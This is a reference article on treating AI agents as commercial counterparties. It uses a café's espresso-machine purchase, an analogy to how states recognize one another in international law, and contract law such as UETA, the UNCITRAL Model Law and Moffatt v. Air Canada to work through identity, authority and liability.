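# Recognizing AI agents as counterparties: identity, credentials, registration and accountability

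## What it means to treat an AI agent as a counterparty

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or dealing with others, with little human direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and conventional programs. A chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also acts on the world outside the conversation, for instance on an airline's booking site. An agent can also work from a loose request and fill in the details itself, whereas a conventional program needs its instructions spelled out.

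Businesses and consumers now let AI agents buy, sell, negotiate and pay, sometimes with another agent on the other side. A counterparty is the other side of a transaction, the party one owes something to and can claim something from. Birch (2026) writes in the essay *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that "Agents do not have money, rights or liabilities. (Yet.)" A seller that deals with a person or a company knows at least roughly whom to pursue if the money doesn't arrive, but an agent has no bank balance of its own and no court can order it to pay.

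Recognition is a decision by a business, a platform or a state to treat an agent as having a given status in its dealings. Two businesses can decide differently about the same agent and both be right, because they have different amounts at stake.

### How much agents buy at present

AI agents make very few purchases so far, though the growth is steep. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, according to New York Times reporting cited by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe handled over the same weekend a year earlier. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that he expected agentic commerce to stay "very small" relative to the rest of the business through the coming year. Visa didn't say how many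 of the 281 billion transactions it processed that year were agent purchases, as Hobart-Williams (2026) noted in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*.

Much of the growth comes from Muse, a personal agent that Meta released on September 8, 2026. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. Meta says that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase exceeds $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Fortune). Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that sells fraud prevention to online stores, puts agent orders in the week of Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, mostly because there were so few in 2025. Forter's figures on order size are more useful. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for purchases people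 made directly, and about 4% of agent orders came to more than $1,000.

Hobart-Williams also mentions research, cited by Mastercard in July, that puts agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide but only 0.2% of their value. On those figures, the average agent order would be about half the size of an ordinary one, whereas Forter finds it more than twice as large. The research predates Muse and Forter's data cover only its own merchants, so the two may be measuring different shoppers. None of these figures counts deals with an agent on both sides. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for such deals, the Personal Agent Protocol, under which a consumer's agent would deal with a business's agent instead of clicking through its website.

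### One purchase and the parties to it

A hypothetical purchase illustrates the problem. It is larger than most purchases agents make today, and agents handle both the buying and the selling.

A café chain needs two espresso machines for a new branch and lets its buying agent spend up to $5,000 on them. The café is the agent's principal, the person or organization for whom the agent acts. It subscribes to the agent from a procurement-software firm, which is the operator, the company that runs the agent. That firm pays an AI company, the model developer, for access to the underlying model. The seller is a kitchen-equipment wholesaler that runs a selling agent on its own servers. The wholesaler is therefore both principal and operator of the selling agent, though another company developed the model.

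Both sides could easily be using the same model. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model set up for one particular user, with its own history, memory and tools, and note that two instances of the same model may behave differently and deserve different treatment. Here one instance is negotiating for a lower price and the other for a higher one, so the wholesaler would learn almost nothing about whom it is dealing with from the model's name.

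The deal then runs as follows.

1. The café's purchasing manager gives the buying agent its task: two machines, no more than $5,000, delivery within a month. The instruction sits in the operator's system. The wholesaler never sees it.
2. The buying agent writes to the selling agent, names the café chain and asks for a price. What reaches the wholesaler is a message with a company's name in it. A fraudster could have sent the same words, and so could a rival fishing for prices.
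3. The selling agent quotes $2,550 a machine, $5,100 in all, from stock. The café now relies on the wholesaler being a real business with machines in a warehouse.
4. The buying agent offers $4,800. It does not mention the $5,000 limit, and the café would not want it to, since a seller who knew the limit would have little reason to go below it. But the same silence leaves the wholesaler unable to tell an offer within the limit from one beyond it.
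5. The selling agent accepts, on terms of $1,200 now and $3,600 on delivery. The café cannot see whether the wholesaler lets its agent knock $300 off a quote, or whether a sales manager will disown the discount in the morning.
6. The selling agent sends bank details. The café relies on the account being the wholesaler's.
7. The buying agent pays the $1,200 deposit. For the first time the wholesaler has something it can confirm in its own records. It still cannot see whether anyone at the café approved the payment, and if nobody did, the café may dispute it and get the money back.
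8. The selling agent confirms the order and the wholesaler sets two machines aside. For the next three weeks the café is out $1,200 and holds a promise, while the wholesaler has turned $4,800 worth of stock away from other buyers on the strength of a quarter of the price. Each relies on the other still being there, solvent and willing, on the day of delivery.

Much of this problem predates AI agents. When a purchasing clerk phones in an order, the wholesaler can't see the clerk's spending limit either. It relies on incidental signs, such as a familiar voice, a job title, and the fact that the clerk would lose a job over a made-up order. An agent supplies none of these by default. Agents are also easy to multiply. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities to undermine a network. Nothing in the eight steps above would stop one person from sending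 the wholesaler five hundred such orders under five hundred café names.

### Four questions that people run together

Birch observes that when a merchant asks who placed an order, the answer now has three parts: which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, and whether they really told it to. For the café's purchase, it helps to divide the answer slightly differently, into four parts.

Identification means picking out one agent from all the others by a name or a number. The seller must first know that it is dealing with an agent, which is less and less safe to assume. On Forter's network in early September 2026, 15% of agent orders went through the store's ordinary web pages, and the rest went through protocols in which the store gives the agent a checkout made for it. By the week of Black Friday, 80% went through the ordinary pages, because Muse and several other agents browse, fill in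 the forms and pay much as a human shopper would. A wholesaler with only a web shop might complete the espresso-machine deal without knowing that software had placed the order.

*Is it really that one?* Authentication is the check that a claimed identity is genuine. The message in step 2 identifies the café's agent but includes no proof that this identity is genuine. Existing systems handle part of this. If the agent logs into an account the café already holds with the wholesaler, its actions count as the café's by default. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that dealings between agents had no comparable system. Card networks and internet companies have since begun to offer agents ways to sign their requests, but two agents that meet for the first time may still have no shared way to check each other's identity.

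*What may it do?* This is the question of authorization. The wholesaler could be certain that it is talking to the café's own agent and still be wrong about the order, because the café might have approved grinders but not espresso machines, or cut the limit to $3,000 the day before. The wholesaler therefore needs a mandate, which is a checkable record of what a principal has allowed an agent to do, up to what amount and until when. Birch complains that the card networks' schemes show a merchant that an agent is registered with the network, but do not by themselves provide portable proof of who its principal is and what that principal has approved. In step 4, the café also has a good commercial reason to conceal its exact limit, so a workable mandate check has to confirm that $4,800 is allowed without revealing that $5,000 would have been.

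Accountability concerns who answers for the agent, including who pays if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity (a human's or a company's) and then linking it to an agent or to its actions. The link need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a legal claim, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber to criminal investigators. The named person or company also need not be the only responsible party. If the buying agent misread its instructions and ordered the wrong machines, the purchasing manager, the café chain and the software firm that operates the agent might each bear a share of the responsibility. Contract law determines how far the agent's messages bind the café chain in the first place.

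Knowing an agent's name is also different from having recourse, a practical way for an injured party to get compensation or another remedy. Birch describes an agent whose chain of authority begins with a shell company; its credential, however sound the cryptography, is "a well-signed statement about nobody." The wholesaler could know which agent this was, whether it was genuine and what it was allowed to spend, and still never receive the $3,600. But if the café had paid all $4,800 in advance by a method it could not reverse, the wholesaler would have had much less need to know who was buying. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) make the same point about people, who must show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

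The café must ask all of these questions too. Birch thinks merchants often miss that a buyer's agent must establish that the seller is a real business, that it is the business it claims to be, and that the bank account is the right one. In the example, the café pays first, so its questions are arguably more pressing during the three weeks before delivery.

### Four levels of recognition

A business can give the agent no status, and a legislature could in principle make it a legal person. There are two levels of status between these. The table shows what each level would change in the café's purchase.

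| Level of recognition | What the agent has | For the wholesaler | For the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No status; the agent is a tool, like a telephone or a web form | It can check only the café itself, by calling the office or looking up the company, or else ask for full payment in advance | It has nothing to set up, but some sellers may refuse the order or demand more money up front |
| Credentialed | A credential (a digitally signed statement that others can check) tracing the agent to a person or organization | It knows before quoting whom it could claim the $3,600 from | It will find it harder to disown the order, and can ask the selling agent for the same proof before paying the deposit |
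| Registered | An entry in a register, with a bond: money set aside in advance, forfeited if the agent or its principal defaults | It has a fund to claim against if the café does not pay | It may have to tie up money in a bond of its own, but can recover its $1,200 from the bond behind the selling agent if the machines never come |
| Legal entity | The capacity to own, owe, sue and be sued in its own name | If the entity buys in its own name, the claim for $3,600 runs against the entity and is worth whatever the entity owns | It may owe nothing beyond what it put into the entity or guaranteed |

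At the first three levels, treating an agent as a counterparty is partly a figure of speech, because the wholesaler negotiates with the agent but the café owes the debt. Only an agent that was itself a legal entity would be a full counterparty, but more recognition does not always mean more protection for the other side. The wholesaler would not obviously be better off swapping a claim against a café chain with premises and takings for a claim against an entity that might hold a few hundred dollars. Hadfield and colleagues include among the risks of legal personhood that a company could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent.

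The levels also differ in who can grant them. The wholesaler can decide on its own to ignore an agent's identity or to insist on a credential. A register needs someone to keep it and someone to hold the bonds. A legal entity needs a state to create it. In August 2026, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill to create a legal entity for agents.

Real proposals do not always fit a single level. Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme in which an agent registers with a third party and receives an identifier that, like a license plate, means nothing by itself but can be traced to a responsible person on request. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's principal and the scope of its authority, depending on how risky the transaction was. The scheme has a register but no bond, so it falls somewhere between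 credentialed and registered. The two agents in a deal can also be at different levels. The wholesaler might give its selling agent a credential to reassure customers while accepting orders from buying agents that have none, as long as the deposit clears.

None of the levels depends on whether an agent is conscious or has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. A limited company can sign contracts and be sued, and nobody infers from this that it has feelings. A newborn child has moral status if anyone does, but cannot place an order with a wholesaler. Hadfield and colleagues also keep the issues separate. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant selectively for practical ends, and the wellbeing of agents as a separate possible ground for granting it. Someone who believes that agents can suffer may want the law to protect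 them, but that case would rest on other evidence and would not settle whether the wholesaler should ship the espresso machines.

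## How states recognize one another, and the tests this gives for agents

After a coup or a declaration of independence, foreign ministries have long had to decide whether to sign treaties with whoever is now in charge, and banks whether to lend to them, often before anyone knows how long the new arrangement will last. International law has doctrines on what such a decision means and who bears the loss if it turns out badly. The wholesaler in the espresso-machine deal faces a small version of the same problem, because its offer comes from something that may not be able to bind anybody. The treaties, judgments and scholars cited in this section do not deal with software, and the comparison with AI agents is this reference's own.

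### What makes something a state

The usual starting point is the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty adopted at the Seventh International Conference of American States. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Fewer than twenty states have ratified the treaty, all of them in the Americas, but lawyers elsewhere use the same list.

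An agent has no people or land, so the list has to be adapted by asking what each item does for outsiders. Population and territory distinguish a state from its neighbors and make it likely that the same state will still exist in ten years. A government gives outsiders someone to talk to who can make the rest of the country comply. A state with the capacity to enter into relations can take on its own obligations, while a province or puppet state can only pass on what another power has decided.

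The four criteria do not cover how a state came into being, so a country formed in a bloody revolution can meet all of them. Origins do matter in one kind of case, because under Article 11 the parties undertake not to recognize territory or special advantages obtained by force.

### Whether recognition records a status or creates it

Lawyers have argued for generations about whether recognition acknowledges a status that a state already has (the declaratory theory) or creates that status (the constitutive theory). The Montevideo Convention follows the declaratory theory. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition, and even before recognition a state may defend itself, pass laws and run courts.

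In *Recognition of states and governments*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Crawford (2019) finds substantial support for the declaratory theory in state practice. Some Arab governments that refuse to recognize Israel have long accused it of breaking humanitarian law, which makes sense only if Israel is a state with obligations even without their recognition. The constitutive theory leaves unclear how many states must recognize a newcomer before it exists, and whether a government that withholds recognition may treat the place as ownerless and annex it. A newcomer might also exist for some states and not for others, which even Hersch Lauterpacht, the theory's most careful defender, called a "grotesque spectacle."

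The declaratory theory's weak point is that somebody has to determine whether a rebel province has a government and whether that government is independent, and the evidence is usually disputed. Lauterpacht argued that "there must be someone to perform the task," and that existing states must do it because there is no impartial international body. To keep them from deciding arbitrarily, he added a legal duty to recognize any entity that qualifies. Crawford replies that a duty to recognize what already qualifies amounts to the declaratory theory. He does concede the practical point that calling a territory a state achieves little if nobody will deal with it as one.

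The two Koreas are a problem for the proposal that United Nations membership should settle statehood for everyone, because they waited some 43 years for admission and presumably had some status in the meantime. Vidmar (2012), in *Explaining the Legal Effects of Recognition*, argues that the role of recognition depends on how the state arises. Recognition only acknowledges the new state if the parent state consents, but collective recognition may help make a region a state if it secedes against the parent's wishes. Finck treats statehood as a process and cites Kosovo and Palestine as cases stuck partway through it, but admits that this still leaves open how many recognitions are enough, and whose.

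Crawford divides recognition into two functions, and this division is the most useful part of his account for agents. A recognizing government makes a finding about whether the other side is a state, which others may weigh as evidence. Recognition also makes possible optional relations, such as exchanging ambassadors or signing bilateral treaties. The wholesaler's decision has the same two parts. When it accepts a credential naming the café as principal, it makes a finding about whether the café sent the agent, and its acceptance does not change that fact. If it then opens an account for the café and lets the agent order on credit, it creates a new relationship.

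### Recognition that is partial, hasty or unspoken

A government may recognize a regime *de facto* (as the one in control) without recognizing it *de jure* (as the lawful one). Crawford warns against generalizing about the difference, because it depends on what the recognizing government meant. That government may doubt that the regime will last, or dislike how it took power. He applies the distinction only to governments and holds that there is no such thing as a *de facto* state.

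English courts have mostly given *de facto* and *de jure* recognition the same effect, but one well-known case complicates this. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, sued in London for assets there after Italy had conquered his country. At the time, Britain recognized Italy as the *de facto* government and him as the *de jure* sovereign, and he won at first instance. Before the appeal, Britain recognized Italy *de jure* as well. The Court of Appeal dated the effect of this back to the *de facto* recognition, so the emperor's claim passed to the king of Italy. He lost assets he had already won because Britain, which was not a party to the case, had changed whom it recognized.

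Recognition can also come too early. A government that recognizes a breakaway region before the region has established itself wrongs the parent state, which may still be fighting to keep it. The United States recognized Panama in November 1903, three days after Panama declared independence from Colombia, while American warships kept Colombian troops away. The United States later paid Colombia $25 million. In commerce, the principal is in Colombia's position. If the wholesaler has no proof yet that a message bearing the café's name is the café's order, but treats it as one and sends an invoice, the café must deal with a debt it never agreed to.

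Under Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention, recognition may be tacit, if some act implies an intention to recognize. Lauterpacht thought only a few acts imply this: signing a bilateral treaty, formally opening diplomatic relations and, probably, giving a foreign consul formal permission to work. Negotiating, sitting at the same conference and joining the same multilateral treaty do not count, so governments can talk to people they do not recognize. But according to Crawford, courts sometimes read more into informal contact than the government intended, and have granted a state's immunity from lawsuits to an authority with which the government had only limited dealings. A business whose selling agent negotiates with anyone runs a similar risk unless it states in advance which exchanges commit it.

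Some governments avoid judging whether other governments are legitimate. In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit, without making that judgment. Britain adopted a similar policy in 1980 and stopped formally recognizing governments, partly because people kept mistaking recognition for approval. It would decide what dealings to have with a new regime based on whether the regime controlled its territory and seemed likely to keep control.

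Crawford calls the practical result "unfortunate" because British courts still had to decide who could act for a foreign state, and the government's answers no longer settled the question. During the Libyan revolution, Britain departed from its policy and certified that it recognized the rebel National Transitional Council as Libya's government, which the council needed to get access to Libya's bank accounts in England. Similarly, a shop can sell to any agent that pays without identifying it, but if two people claim the same refund, the shop needs to know whom the agent was acting for.

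### Five cases

In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the armed forces to overthrow the president. He held an election, won it by some 61,000 votes to 259, and governed for two years without serious resistance. Twenty states recognized his government. The United States refused because he had seized power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy also withheld recognition. Tinoco's government fell in 1919, and in August 1920 the restored congress annulled its contracts. Britain then brought claims for the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in banknotes from the Tinoco period, and for an oil company that held a concession to explore half the country.

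The arbitrator was William H. Taft, chief justice of the United States, whose award appears in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime was not a government because so many states had refused to recognize it, and that Britain, having refused too, could not now rely on the regime's acts. Taft rejected both arguments. He reasoned that refusal of recognition is usually good evidence that a regime lacks control, but it carries less weight when the refusing states were judging how the regime came to power. He found that Tinoco had clearly been in control and so could bind his successors. Britain's earlier refusal did not bar its claims, because the new government had not relied on that refusal to its detriment.

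Both companies still lost most of what they wanted. As the regime collapsed, the bank had paid $200,000 to Tinoco and his brother, half of it as four years' advance salary and expenses for a diplomatic post the brother would obviously never fill. Taft held that the bank had to show it had supplied the money for legitimate government use, which it could not do. The bank received only a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained from the brother's estate. The oil concession failed under Tinoco's own constitution, because one chamber had approved tax exemptions that only the whole congress could grant. Dealing with a real government therefore did not save either claim, because the bank had ignored obvious warning signs and the oil company had relied on officials who exceeded their powers.

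After the division of Germany, one Carl Zeiss foundation operated at Jena in the east and another at Heidenheim in the west, and they fought over the optics trademark. An application to register it in Karachi led to the appeal in vLex's *Carl Zeiss Heidenheim v Carl Zeiss Jena*. The Jena side also sued in London, in *Carl Zeiss v Rayner and Keeler*, which lawyers usually cite by its 1967 report. Its opponents argued that its solicitors had no authority to act for the foundation. That authority came from a local council set up under a 1952 East German law, and Britain did not recognize East Germany. The Court of Appeal therefore treated the council as a nullity.

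The House of Lords reversed that decision in May 1966. *Das Urteil des House of Lords in Sachen Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung v. Rayner* (1966) reproduces Lord Reid's reasoning at length. He reasoned that because Britain had certified that the Soviet Union was entitled to govern the eastern zone, an English court could not treat East Germany as a sovereign state, only as a subordinate body through which the Soviet Union governed. A sovereign cannot disclaim what such a body does, so the court had to give effect to the council's acts. Lord Reid also pointed out that, on the opposite view, an East German company could neither sue nor be sued in England, and English courts would have to treat couples married under East German law as unmarried and their children as illegitimate.

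Crawford describes this device as virtually a legal fiction, since East Germany insisted on its independence. It is much less of a fiction for an AI agent, because the café really did set the buying agent to work. Lord Wilberforce's view on proof of delegation applies poorly to agents, though. He thought it "unduly formalistic" to demand a document in which Moscow had delegated its powers, but he had the Foreign Office's certificate to establish who stood behind East Germany. The wholesaler has no such certificate, so it has good reason to ask for a document showing that the café delegated its powers to the agent.

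Manchukuo raised a harder problem, because Japan, which created it, had no right to be in Manchuria. Japanese troops overran the region, in northeastern China, from September 1931. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, notified Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by breaking the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war. This became known as the Stimson doctrine. Manchukuo was proclaimed an independent state two months later. The League of Nations found that the independence movement was not genuine and had succeeded only because the Japanese army was present, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Japan in Manchuria*. In February 1933 the League adopted a resolution committing its members to act on Manchuria only in concert (League of Nations, 1933). Hansard (1933)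 records that the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told Parliament in November that Britain had accepted the League's technical recommendations on non-recognition. Refusing recognition denied Manchukuo a place among states but did not remove Japan, which controlled it until 1945.

South Africa set Transkei aside for Xhosa speakers under apartheid and declared it independent in October 1976. Transkei had a population, a parliament and a flag, and no foreign army occupied it. But most of its budget came from South Africa, the only United Nations member to recognize it. The General Assembly declared the independence invalid the same day and called on all governments to have no dealings with Transkei. In 1978 Transkei broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa but continued to depend on its money. In the *Gur Corporation* case, the English Court of Appeal followed *Carl Zeiss* and treated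 the neighboring homeland of Ciskei as a subordinate body of South Africa. An American court also gave little weight to legal form when East Germany turned a government agency into a supposedly separate legal person so that it could join a lawsuit over two paintings. The court found that the state still controlled the agency and refused to hear the agency's claim.

The last case concerns the people who live under an unrecognized government. South Africa had administered South West Africa, now Namibia, under an international mandate, and stayed after the United Nations ended it. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1971) found South Africa's presence illegal. UN member states had to refrain from treaties in which South Africa claimed to act for Namibia, withdraw their consular agents from the territory, and avoid economic dealings that might entrench South African authority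 there. But the court said non-recognition should not deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation. South Africa's official acts for the territory were invalid, but other states could not ignore acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages if ignoring them would only hurt the inhabitants.

The court added that South Africa remained answerable to other states for what it did in Namibia, despite having no right to be there, because liability depends on physical control rather than title. English judges have made a similar distinction to protect ordinary life. In *Gur Corporation*, Lord Donaldson distinguished between putting a government outside the law and treating its people as outlaws who cannot marry or buy goods on credit. This protection does not extend to public acts such as regulating aviation, so an English court upheld a refusal to let a Turkish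 airline fly between Britain and the unrecognized state in northern Cyprus.

### Six questions for an agent

These doctrines and cases suggest six questions for a business, platform or state that must decide what status to give an agent.

1. **Is there a distinct and lasting unit?** States have land and people, so outsiders can tell them apart and know where to find them. The wholesaler needs something comparable for the three weeks between deposit and delivery, during which the operator might replace the model underneath the buying agent or start a second copy of it. Taft relied on a principle that governments come and go while the nation keeps its obligations. That suggests attaching the debt to whatever lasts longest, which here is the café chain and not the software.

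2. **Who controls it?** Manchukuo and Transkei had their own officials, but other governments looked at who kept those officials in office. For the buying agent, the answer has several parts, since the café sets the task, the operator can alter the agent or switch it off, and the model developer can change how the model behaves. Control matters in opposite ways for states and agents. Dependence on somebody else counts against a would-be state. For an agent that merely carries a credential, dependence on a known and solvent café is just what the wholesaler hopes to find. It becomes a worry again if the agent has a company of its own, because the company may be a shell for whoever really decides.

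3. **Can it make and keep commitments?** The Costa Rican oil company dealt with a government that existed, controlled the country and was willing to sign, and still got nothing, because the chamber that approved the deal lacked the power. The wholesaler would be in the same position if the café's limit were $3,000 and its agent agreed to pay $4,800. Keeping a commitment takes money as well as authority, so the wholesaler also needs to know where the remaining $3,600 will come from.

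4. **Does recognition record these facts or create them?** Who runs an agent, and what it may spend, are facts before anyone issues a credential. A credential that misstates them is simply wrong and should give way to better evidence. A bond, or legal personality, does not exist until somebody grants it. Taft's point about motives applies to the facts. If a marketplace bans an operator's agents because the operator is a competitor, the wholesaler learns almost nothing about whether they pay their debts. A ban that followed forty unpaid orders would tell it a good deal.

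5. **What follows if recognition is refused?** Crawford cites a list by the lawyer Colin Warbrick of five things a government may mean when it says that it does not recognize an entity. It may be taking no position, pursuing a political aim, or holding that the entity does not yet qualify. It may also be obeying a treaty or customary rule, or an order of the Security Council. A shop that turns an agent away may similarly have no policy on agents, dislike them, doubt this one's credential, or be under a legal duty to refuse, and the café's best response differs in each case. The Namibia opinion adds a concern for bystanders. If the wholesaler blocks an operator after a run of forged orders, the operator's honest customers should still be able to cancel a purchase, collect a refund or report a faulty machine.

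6. **What happens to past deals when it ends?** Costa Rica tried to wipe out everything Tinoco's government had signed, and Taft did not accept that a change of government was reason enough. The café should not escape its $3,600 debt by canceling its subscription to the buying agent in the second week. Haile Selassie's lawsuit is a warning about dates. When an issuer withdraws a credential, other parties need to know whether the withdrawal counts from that day or reaches back. A credential that has expired can leave earlier orders untouched. One that a fraudster obtained under a false name was never good, and somebody has to bear the loss on the orders it supported.

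### Where the comparison fails

New states are rare enough for foreign ministers to consider each on its merits, and even a state that breaks up leaves only a handful of successors to argue over its treaties. An operator can start thousands of agents at almost no cost, each with the same memory and an equal claim to be the original. Judging each agent individually is therefore impractical for small purchases, so recognition has to be automatic. It also has to rest on something harder to copy than software, such as a verified person, a company or a sum of money. Otherwise, if a seller limits each unknown agent to one order on credit, an operator can get around the limit by starting more agents.

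Agents also differ from states in having owners. Under the Montevideo Convention, states are legally equal and none may interfere in another's affairs. Agents have no such protection, so the café's operator may rewrite the buying agent overnight, and the café may dismiss it in the middle of a negotiation. Article 6 of the Convention also makes recognition of states "unconditional and irrevocable." Practice is looser than that, and Crawford accepts that governments can always withdraw recognition in the political sense, though in law only a change of circumstances justifies it. Permanent recognition would be reckless for an agent, because the café needs to end the buying agent's authority within seconds if a thief takes it over.

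The largest difference is that states have no authority above them. Lauterpacht gave existing states the job of judging newcomers only because no impartial body existed to do it. The café, the wholesaler and the operator are all subject to courts that can decide whether the café is bound, order it to pay and seize its property if it refuses. The wholesaler's opinion of the agent does not settle any of this. A legislature can also end the argument between the two theories for its own territory by specifying which statuses a register or court creates and which facts it merely records. Ignoring an agent's status is less risky than Estrada's policy was for governments, because the wholesaler can usually still sue the café. That protection is weaker if the principal is a shell company in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment. The wholesaler is then in nearly the same position as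 the Royal Bank of Canada in 1919, and would do well to find out who is behind the agent before handing anything over.

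## Dealing with agents without giving them any status

A business can trade with an AI agent without giving it any status. Contract law already mostly treats the agent as a tool and holds the person using it to the deal, much as a company must pay for what it orders by fax.

### The rules on contracts that machines make

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA covers "electronic agents," meaning programs that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract for the parties using them even if no human saw the messages or knew the terms. The café therefore can't argue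 that, because nobody there read the exchange, it never meant to buy. According to the official comments, the necessary intention lies in the decision to program the machine and use it.

UETA leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. Section 9 attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the act of their electronic agent. The wholesaler may prove this with any evidence, such as an access code, a letterhead or a history of similar orders.

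The commissioners were thinking of simpler machines, like the carmaker's computer in their example, which orders parts when its inventory data fall within preset limits. But they foresaw that AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The café's limit is written in ordinary English that the model has to interpret, so an agent that exceeds it is the kind of case they left to the courts.

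The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the newer Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Earlier UN texts were written on the assumption that the parties ran their own systems, but this one allows for systems run by third parties. The procurement-software firm therefore does not become the buyer of espresso machines just because the buying agent runs on its servers.

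Under Article 8, the other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is optional because the drafters thought existing law could deal with such cases and worried that a special rule might interfere with it.

Under agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, an employee has actual authority to do what the employer has asked. Apparent authority can commit the employer to more, if the other side reasonably believes that the employee has authority because of something the employer said or did. The employee's own assurance is not enough. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not legal agents. A court would therefore have to apply apparent authority to the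 café's software by analogy.

### When the buying agent spends $7,200

Suppose the selling agent offers three machines at $2,400 each, and the buying agent accepts and pays a quarter of the price, $1,800, as a deposit. The café now has an order for $7,200, which is $2,200 over its limit and one machine more than it needs. The purchasing manager finds out the next morning and refuses to go ahead.

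| Rule | Who owes the $7,200 | What the wholesaler must prove | The café's best defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, sections 9 and 14 | Probably the café | That the café's own agent accepted the offer | Mistake, if the wholesaler had reason to know of the error |
| Model Law, article 7 | The café, as the user | That the café was using this system to buy equipment, or that an agreed procedure attributes the order to it | Somebody else was using the system |
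| Model Law, article 8, where a state has enacted it | The café, unless both conditions for a way out are met | Depends on local law, since the article does not allocate the burden of proof | It could not have expected the order, and the wholesaler should have realized this |
| Apparent authority | The café, but only if its own conduct suggested that the agent could spend this much | That conduct, and a reasonable belief based on it | The wholesaler had only the agent's word |

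The café's spending limit gives it little protection under UETA or the Model Law, because the wholesaler never saw it. Costa Rica's constitution, which defeated the oil company's claim against the Tinoco government, was public. UETA lets a buyer cancel some mistaken orders, but only if the buyer is an individual who made the error while dealing with a machine that gave no chance to correct it. The commissioners class a machine's own mistake as a "system error" and leave it mainly to the general law of mistake. Under that law, the café might get out of the contract if it did not bear the risk of the error and the wholesaler had reason to know of it. But an order for three machines at a normal price looks like any other order. The café would have a much better case if its agent had ordered thirty, or had agreed to pay $7,200 for two machines that the selling agent had just quoted at $5,100.

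The café kept its limit secret to get a better price, and the secrecy now counts against it. But suppose the buying agent had mentioned the limit and the selling agent had persuaded it to spend $7,200 anyway. No human at the wholesaler would have known about the limit. Under section 15 of UETA, a message can count as received even if nobody is aware of it, but that does not settle whether the wholesaler knew what it contained. UNCITRAL considered a rule for judging the state of mind of a party that acts through software. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but UNCITRAL eventually left the question to judges.

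The wholesaler has the most to prove under apparent authority. This is the café's first order, and a message in the café's name proves only what the agent claimed. Five earlier orders of about $7,000, all paid without complaint, would be far better evidence. If the agent were a human who had exceeded their authority, the wholesaler could usually sue that person instead for claiming authority they lacked. It can't do that with software, which owns nothing. So the wholesaler is better off if the court treats the agent as a tool than if it treats the agent like an employee.

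### What courts and tribunals have decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The policy on a page the chatbot linked to did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

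The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The claim in *Moffatt* was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, so the decision does not establish that companies must keep their chatbots' promises. The claim succeeded because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision does not settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental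 step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind other courts.

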